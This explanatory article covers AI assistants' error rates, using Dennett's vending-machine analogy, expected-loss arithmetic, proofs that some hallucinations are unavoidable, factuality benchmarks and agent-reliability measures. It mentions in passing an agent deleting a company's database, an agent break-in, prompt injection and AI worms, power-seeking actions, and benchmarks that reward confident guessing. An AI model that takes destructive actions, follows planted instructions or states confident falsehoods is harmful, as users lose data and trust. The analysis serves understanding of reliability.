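# Error rates in AI assistants that can be reduced but not eliminated, and the comparison with a vending machine

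## Error rates and the comparison with a vending machine

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that uses a large language model to respond to requests in ordinary language. A language model is a statistical system that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. People use assistants to look things up, write and summarise documents, produce computer code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks such as booking travel or sorting files. Assistants sometimes make false statements or misread instructions, and occasionally they take an action that nobody wanted. Their error rate, the share of attempts that go wrong, has fallen as the models have improved but has not reached zero.

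A machine can fail sometimes and still be worth using. Vending machines occasionally take the money without dispensing a drink, but people keep using them because a failure costs only a couple of dollars, is noticed immediately and has no further consequences. How far the same tolerance should extend to AI assistants depends on what their failures are like and what the assistants are able to do, as well as on how often they fail.

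### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call "sampling". It adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

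If an assistant only produces text, a person has to act on that text before any harm is done, but an agent acts by itself. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as searching the web, running a command or sending an email. The model outputs a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A mistake in the middle of the loop can therefore change something in the world, and the next step starts from the changed situation.

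Sampling is the obvious reason the same request can bring different answers, but answers can vary even without it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where chance should play no part, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 giving it as New York City.

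The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes requests from many people in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add the numbers, so each user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. Once He had rewritten the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change also made the calculations slower. In a test on a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

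Determinism has little to do with whether answers are true. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and people often blame an assistant's mistakes on its lack of this property. The blog post *Nondeterminism's not the problem* rightly objects to that. The Feynman answers varied between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct. It is worse for an assistant to be consistently wrong. The mathematician John D. Cook (2025), in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, gives the example of an assistant that names Chicago as the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. A deterministic assistant with that flaw would answer Chicago every time anyone asked the question in those words, so asking again would be useless. With a system that varies, asking again can help a good deal, provided that the user can recognise a good result. If each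 attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, three in a row all fail once in 1,000. Determinism does let engineers reproduce a fault and find its cause.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024) that most people expect of AI what they expect of ordinary software. They distinguished capability from reliability. A system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but does not do it reliably. Ad targeting and weather forecasting are useful at about that level because they only have to beat what came before, but an AI travel agent that booked the right destination nine times in ten would fail as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the techniques that get a system to 90% would get it to 100%. They concluded that companies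 would have to adapt AI to users' expectations, because ordinary users were not going to learn the workarounds that experts use without thinking.

Their 90% is an illustration, not a measurement, and models have improved a good deal since 2024. The argument also confuses consistency with correctness, which the Feynman experiment separates. A customer who lands in the wrong city is angry because the city is wrong, and wouldn't be comforted to learn that the program sends every such customer there. People mostly want software to be right, though they tolerate a fair amount that isn't. In *Building AI products*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes asking ChatGPT about an Indian visa application just after he had completed one online. He found most of its points partly or completely wrong, but he says the official website was very buggy too. Evans calls his test unfair because a language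 model is not a database, and he notes a tendency to conclude from such failures that the models are useless.

### What counts as a mistake

Counting errors requires a standard of correctness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point with a vending machine in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). His example is the "two-bitser", the device in an American soft-drink machine that accepts or rejects quarters. A quarter normally puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. The device sometimes makes mistakes, either entering Q for a slug, a worthless piece of metal, or failing to enter Q for a good quarter.

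If the device is shipped to Panama, it will accept the Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has a different design but matches the US quarter in weight, thickness, diameter and material. Accepting the quarter-balboa is correct there, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake, even though the mechanism hasn't changed. Dennett concludes that only the shared intention of the people who design, own and use the device makes it a detector of quarters, and that its states are correct or mistaken only relative to that intention.

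The right answer is clear when a user asks for the capital of Illinois, but many requests to assistants have no such clear standard. If an agent asked to tidy up a project folder deletes the old drafts, one user might be grateful and another might lose a week's work. The error rate on such tasks depends partly on the standard the graders chose, and two sets of graders could report quite different rates from the same records. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, including cases where it follows the literal words to an absurd result, such as providing a coffee plantation to someone who wanted a cup of coffee. Such a measure would be useful, but someone would first have to decide what the request meant.

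Dennett went further, arguing that where the evidence supports more than one interpretation of what a thing is for, no hidden fact decides between them. He applied the same rule to human thoughts. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Tyler Burge disagreed, holding that thoughts have a definite content whether or not anyone can identify it. The dispute matters less for assistants than it might seem, because users can often say what they meant when asked. But some users will not have made up their minds about the drafts until they are asked, and Dennett's account seems to fit those cases better. In either case, an agent that asks before deleting has a standard to meet, which it may lack if it guesses.

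### Frequency, severity and expected loss

An error rate needs a unit, such as per answer, per step, per task or per hour, because the same agent can have very different rates in different units. For example, an agent that errs in 1% of its steps fails about 40% of 50-step tasks if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.

The rate also leaves out severity, which is how much harm one failure does. Expected loss combines the two. For each kind of failure, multiply its probability by its cost, then add up the results:

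expected loss per task = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

where p is the probability that a given kind of failure happens during the task and c is what it costs. The figures in the following example are invented.

| System | How often it fails | Cost of one failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | 1 in 200 purchases | $2 | 1 cent per purchase |
| Assistant with small failures | 1 in 100 tasks | $5 | 5 cents per task |
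| Assistant with rare disasters | 1 in 100,000 tasks | $1 million | $10 per task |

The assistant with rare disasters fails a thousand times less often than the one with small failures, so it would come out far ahead in a ranking by error rate, but its expected loss is 200 times as large. Engineers could bring that loss down to 5 cents by cutting the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 million. Limiting the loss from each failure to $5,000 would have the same effect and may require only a backup or a spending limit.

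A real assistant probably has both kinds of failure. With the invented figures, its expected loss would be $10.05 per task, nearly all of it from disasters that most users never see. A firm that gives such an assistant 1,000 tasks has an expected loss from disasters of $10,000, but this combines a 99% chance of losing nothing to a disaster with a 1% chance of losing a million dollars or more. The firm will almost certainly conclude from its own experience that the assistant is safe. Because expected loss is an average, it is a fair guide for an insurer with thousands of clients but a poor one for a small company that a single disaster would bankrupt.

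Cook advises anyone considering AI for a task to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of validating the output. Image generation does well on both counts because a bad picture rarely hurts anyone and is easy to judge at a glance. In the invented example, a check that costs $3 per task and catches nine disasters in ten would cut the total from $10 to $4. For the assistant with small failures, a check that costs more than 5 cents cannot pay for itself.

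Some errors may remain however good the model becomes, and this part of the error rate is called the irreducible error. The term only makes sense together with the assumptions behind it. For instance, there is a proof that some false answers are unavoidable under certain conditions. One assumption is nearly always that the system has to answer. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but nobody would use it. Declining to answer or act, which researchers call abstention, reduces errors but leaves some questions unanswered and some tasks undone.

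### Rare failures at large volume

A failure that happens in one conversation in a million is a negligible risk to a person having one conversation, but over 12 billion conversations it happens about 12,000 times. The expected loss per conversation stays the same as the number of conversations grows. However, failures too rare for any test to show begin to occur, and then occur regularly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If a failure has probability p on each query and queries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure, that chance is 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries and 63% in a test of a million. Not seeing the failure in 1,000 queries is therefore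 almost no evidence that it is absent.

Jones and colleagues try to get round this by estimating the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording whether a single output shows it. They can do this even when the probability is tiny. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that these rise with the number of queries regularly enough to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a loose margin, and the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They also concern behaviour such as giving out dangerous chemical information or taking power-seeking actions, and everyday mistakes might not follow the same curve.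 Even a rough forecast is useful, though, because it can warn of a failure that nobody has yet seen.

The expected number of failures is 12,000 whether or not they are independent, because expected values add either way. Independence affects how the failures are spread. They might be scattered over a year and across the world, or a single change to the model might cause them all in one afternoon. Customer-service departments and emergency services would treat these two cases differently.

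### Five conditions for tolerating an unreliable machine

Other writers have compared language models with coin-operated machines to make points about variation in output. *Why Does an AI Never Repeat Itself?*, a newsletter article, uses the vending machine as an example of something that always gives the same output, and *The Insight Gacha* likens a language model to a slot machine, whose payout is random. The comparison here is about what happens after a failure, which bears on whether to tolerate errors. A vending machine's failures are tolerable because five conditions hold: the loss is capped, the failure is visible at once, failures are independent of each other, nobody can trigger them at will for gain, and someone can put things right. The cases below, which include the deletion of a company's database and a break-in by OpenAI's agents, test how far assistants meet these conditions.

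A vending machine that fails can lose a customer no more than the two dollars they put in, because it has no access to their bank account. The most damage an AI agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning the actions it is technically able to take whether or not anyone asked for them. If it can delete every file a company owns, the largest possible loss is the value of those files, and a lower error rate doesn't change that maximum. The limit is harder to state for an assistant that only answers questions, because it depends on what the reader does with a wrong answer.

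AI assistants compare worst with a vending machine in how visible their errors are. An empty tray is obvious, but a language model's output is, as Cook puts it, plausible by construction, so a wrong answer tends to look like a right one. An assistant that gets the capital of Illinois wrong will name Chicago, never Seattle. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a working system that answered questions from a database. When the version with fixed rules failed, it openly declined to answer and offered the user a way to recover. A model that wrote the whole database query itself failed by giving fluent answers with no sign that anything was wrong. The developers kept the rule-based version in service for most of the system's life, although it covered substantially fewer questions, because people took the output as fact rather than inspecting it as a draft. Its eventual replacement was less deterministic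 but still left all arithmetic to the database and kept a partial record for checking. This is one team's experience with one application, but it suggests that engineers who must choose between determinism and visible errors can more safely give up determinism.

Some errors are visible only to people with the right knowledge or enough time. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how AI products go wrong before anyone builds them, contrasts a spelling mistake, which any reader can spot, with a fitness tracker that miscounts steps. It considers how hard an error is to fix separately from how easy it is to notice. Warnings help only partly, because people stop heeding them when too many are false. According to the study, a model from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed partly because its frequent false alarms wore clinicians out.

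When one vending machine jams, others keep working. Copies of an AI assistant share a model, so they all have its flaws, and a request that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too. Conventional software has the same weakness. For example, one faulty update can stop computers around the world.

An error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often an assistant will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. Dennett considered this kind of deliberate abuse in his vending machine example, the two-bitser. If slugs became common, owners would pay for better detectors and counterfeiters would improve their slugs, until further engineering was no longer worth the money, since no mechanism is foolproof. Until slugs become common, a rudimentary detector is the sensible choice, because guarding against "negligible abuses" costs more than it saves. This reasoning depends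 on the abuses being negligible. They are for a vending machine, where the reward for a good slug is one soft drink, but an agent with access to email and bank accounts offers a far larger reward. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model then follows as an instruction, and to the theoretical possibility of AI worms that spread from one user's assistant to another's. They had seen many demonstrations but no such worm in real use, and they did not know whether this was because of good defences or a lack of targets.

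Putting a mistake right takes a person with the authority and means to do it. A vending machine has an owner who can refund two dollars. In *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, the economist Joshua Gans describes an AI teaching assistant whose makers could not promise professors that it would never state a falsehood. They told the professors what they were aiming for, let them decide whether to accept a small risk, and built in an easy way to correct mistakes. Most of the mistakes came from errors or unclear passages in the professors' own course material. This approach works because someone can undo the effects of a wrong answer about a course with reasonable effort and expense. That is usually not true of a payment to a fraudster or a leaked medical record. The agent also cannot make amends itself. Willison regards accountability as the one remaining difference between human staff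 and agents, and quotes a statement from a 1979 IBM training slide that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that when developers present statistical errors as inevitable, they make it harder to assign blame for the harm those errors cause. Programmers have long excused bugs as unavoidable, and machine learning strengthens that excuse because many experts regard a certain rate of misclassification as normal for the method. The comparison with a vending machine could easily be used the same way, which is an objection to the whole defence. But the owner of a vending machine owes a refund for a jam even though some jams are unavoidable, and publishing the jam rate does not remove that obligation. Similarly, a company that deploys an assistant cannot reduce its error rate to zero, but it is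 responsible for deciding which accounts and files the assistant can reach and whether to keep a backup.

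## A proof that some false answers are unavoidable

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that one kind of language model must produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. They also argued that the models people use could avoid many of these falsehoods by declining to answer, but that the usual tests discourage models from doing so.

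Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. For example, Adam Kalai and his colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by fitting it to a very large collection of text, so that the probabilities it assigns come close to how often such text occurs. In post-training, they adjust the base model to behave as an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer. The proof is about base models.

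The proof can't show that every model makes mistakes, because some don't. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free training text. But both fail at the job of pretraining, which is to match the language as a whole rather than one reply or some memorised passages.

### Using a text generator as a judge

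The proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.

Now imagine a quiz. Half the items come from the same source as the training data, so they are all valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The task is to sort the valid items from the errors. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the item counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as an error. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, errᵢᵢᵥ (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

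err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the model's output made up of statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution made up of those same statements.

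The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half quiz. If the rule accepts a false statement as valid, the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The rule can also reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% must be errors.

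The bound can be tight, as when a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

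If the model always replies "I don't know" instead, and that counts as valid, the rule still rejects the right date. But δ is now 1, because that reply never occurs in this training text. The bound falls below zero, so it no longer rules anything out.

### Why base models are calibrated

The result therefore depends on δ being small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement than this, because δ only compares totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it even if the model had learned nothing about language.

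Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It is designed to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that does occur. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of this loss as the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements are scaled up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so an easy improvement remains. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

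### Facts that appear only once

The inequality turns a question about false statements into one about which statements are hard to classify. Spelling follows patterns, and base models seldom misspell words. A model can get a person's birthday right only by luck or because the training data contained it, since birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result for such arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has a single right answer, which can be written in only one way and is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" always counts as valid. They also assume that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. The result holds for any training method.

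A question is a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, a calibrated base model will get about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million statements, the two middle terms take off about 2 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18%. With one million statements they take off more than 12 points, and the floor is below 8%.

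The model could memorise all the singletons and get them right. They matter because we can use them to estimate how much is missing from the data, by a method that Alan Turing devised. If one in five of the birthday notices a person has read was the only one about its subject, roughly one in five of the notices they read next will be about somebody new. A calibrated model has to guess those people's birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

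A method that memorises every answer in the training data and picks a random date for anyone whose date isn't there is calibrated, and with 100 million statements its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The lower bound of 18% is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The assumptions are idealised, but Kalai and colleagues expect that dropping most of them would raise error rates, because real training text contains mistakes, users ask questions unlike those in the data, and there are many ways to phrase a fact. The assumption that facts are random is an exception. Real facts are often connected, so a model can sometimes infer a person's nationality from other details about them, and the minimum error rate for facts like that would be lower.

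The theorem does not make every mistake unavoidable, either. Capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound would allow a model to get them all right. If an assistant names Chicago as the capital of Illinois, the error has another cause. The same is true of invented references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in Nature, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Better models can remove some errors of this sort. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

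### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated model of language, as the inequality implies.

Adding many "I don't know" replies to the training text would not eliminate false answers, because the theorem holds for any proportion of such replies. A base model learns to give them about as often as the text does, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the answer. Post-training has to teach it to do that, which moves the model away from the text it learned from.

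Post-training has reduced hallucinations but not removed them, and the researchers attribute much of the problem to tests. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. The researchers examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of 10, and its instructions suggest that an unhelpful reply would get 3 or 4 and a fair one containing hallucinations 5 or 6. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

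"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a remedy, which is to state the scoring rule in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

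| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

The penalty makes the score reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up meaning for an acronym, which is usually harmless, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, but telling the model the size of the deduction is new. The drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that users rarely state a threshold. A model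 could learn to be careful when the instructions name a penalty and keep guessing when they don't.

### What factuality tests have found

OpenAI's post illustrates the problem with 2025 results from two of its own models, tested without web search on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

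The older o4-mini answered more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, by two percentage points. But only 24% of the answers it gave were right, against 46% for the newer model. If each right answer had earned a point and each wrong answer had lost one, o4-mini would have scored −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, so both would have done better by declining every question.

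When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2026 article, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions and got 21% wrong. After they added an instruction that only right answers would earn credit, it declined just 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, slightly above o4-mini's 20%, and its share of wrong answers rose to 77%. A model's error rate on factual questions therefore depends partly on its instructions.

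The researchers also told four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, that they would lose 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer. All four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid a negative score.

Models have improved since then. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that independently tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it, and declining to answer does neither, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, the leading models scored only slightly above 0. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The company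 has revised the benchmark since launch, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large for one year.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the company's description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined to answer about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, with an index of 54, because it made fewer mistakes. Its accuracy was no higher than 68%, so by the same formula it got at most 14% wrong. The questions are hard by design, so error rates on everyday requests are probably much lower.

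### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that every language model hallucinates on some inputs, whatever its design, training method or data. They define the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for each input, and count any other output as a hallucination.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A stronger version makes the correct answer to question 100 differ from the answers of all the models from 1 to 100, and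 likewise for every other number. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions, because it is wrong about every question from its own number onwards.

The proof constructs this truth only to make the models on the list wrong, which is not how the answers to real questions came about. Xu and colleagues argue that the limit also applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. At most, that shows that any given model will get some questions wrong, without showing whether anyone will ever ask them.

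The definition also counts declining as a failure whenever a correct answer exists. The program with the table and the calculator therefore hallucinates constantly under this definition, but never under Kalai's. The two papers differ less in their mathematics than in whether they count "I don't know" as a mistake. Kalai's definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant, because an open refusal and a confident falsehood have very different consequences.

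Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but show that it implies little about how often hallucinations occur. Even an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, they ask a question beyond the twentieth only about once in a million times. They prove that, whatever the correct answers are and whatever people tend to ask, some training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough correct data.

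The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses rote memorisation, which needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They do not recommend using this method. Their result is a good rebuttal of the claim that computability explains the false answers people see, but it gives little reason to expect fewer of them. It is also consistent with the theorem about singletons, because a data set big enough for rote learning would contain nearly everything users ask, and hardly any of its facts would appear only once.

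### A theory of error rates

The diagonal argument is about whether errors occur at all, while *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies how often they occur. It uses a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a "language", which here means an infinite set of strings, from a collection that the algorithm has in advance. The opponent then reveals the strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that belongs to the language and that the opponent has not yet revealed.

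In the original game, the algorithm succeeds only if it eventually stops making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that this is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many mistakes but limit the long-run share of steps with mistakes. For example, an algorithm that made mistakes only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make infinitely many, but its long-run error rate would be zero.

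They found that this tolerance matters because, for some collections, no algorithm can ever stop making mistakes, but one can keep their long-run rate at zero. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is also a collection that an algorithm can handle at that error rate but at no lower one. A minimum error rate of 5% or 50% can therefore be a property of the task, which no improvement to the algorithm would remove. In the worst case, the opponent can keep any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

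The paper also shows that an error rate per step can make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. An algorithm that mostly repeats the same few correct strings will have a low rate even if most of the different strings it produces are wrong. When the researchers banned repetition, they found the same range of minimum error rates. They also measured breadth, the share of the language that the algorithm ever produces, and showed that a collection can both limit breadth and force a minimum error rate.

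These lower bounds on error all apply to uncountable collections of languages. There are only countably many computer programs, so any such collection includes languages that no program can recognise, and few of the tasks people give to assistants are likely to be of that kind. The theorems don't give a minimum error rate for any real model. In the game, the algorithm must also output a string at every step, so it can't pass.

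### What "irreducible" means, and the cost of declining

For a system that must always answer, the unavoidable errors come from questions whose answers its training data neither contain nor imply. For a system that may decline, nobody has proved that the error rate must be above zero, and nobody could without also requiring the system to answer some share of the questions. In the birthday example, a model that recited every date in its training data and declined the rest would make no errors and still answer about four-fifths of the questions. The model would lack answers to the remaining fifth, and developers decide whether users get false dates or "I don't know" for those.

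Real models cannot separate what they know from what they don't so cleanly, and some of the answers they withhold would have been right. Kalai and colleagues measured this in 2026 with a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, compares the answers and declines if they conflict. The table shows the SimpleQA results with and without the safeguard, when the prompt mentions no penalty. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

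| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones it avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The other three models lost fewer right answers for each error they avoided. The safeguard also requires running the model three times for each question.

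A model can decline too often, and a low hallucination rate does not show that a model is useful. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's results was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the most accurate. Someone who gets "I don't know" has to look the answer up elsewhere, which may be worse than an occasional mistake about something trivial. Declining is more disruptive when the model is an agent, because work stops while it waits for a reply. In a 50-step task, an agent that asked for help at one step in ten would interrupt its user five times.

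## Fourteen models tested for reliability over eighteen months

Tests of factual knowledge usually ask each question once. An agent that handles refunds has to get similar tasks right again and again, even though customers word their requests differently and software sometimes breaks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how well agents do this. The Princeton team includes Arvind Narayanan, who with Kapoor had distinguished capability from reliability in 2024. The team found that new models were much more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

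The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. The scores below come from the final version, which corrects one of the measures and covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two customer-service agents each succeed in 92% of attempts. One always fails on the same 8% of requests, perhaps those that involve two currencies, while the other has an 8% chance of failing on any request. Once a company has found the pattern in the first agent's failures, it can send two-currency requests to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with the second agent, because every request is equally likely to fail. Random failures are also harder to debug, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article by a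 developer of recruitment agents.

Retrying a task, or taking the most common of several answers, can help with random failures, but not if the assistant has already sent a refund to the wrong account on its first attempt.

Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

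pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8 is 99.999999%), but it will probably also fail at least once (pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%). If it always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth, both measures would be 90%. For the two agents with a 92% success rate, pass^8 is 92% if the same tasks always fail and 51% if failures are random.

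Real agents fall somewhere in between. The Working Prototype gives early results from τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, in which the best agents completed fewer than half of the retail tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in every one of eight runs. If agents had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, they would complete only about 0.4% of the tasks in all eight runs.

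### What the Princeton team measured

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found that the same four properties recurred. Consistency means doing the same thing every time, and robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Predictability means being able to tell when a failure is likely. Safety, which they define narrowly, covers how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does.

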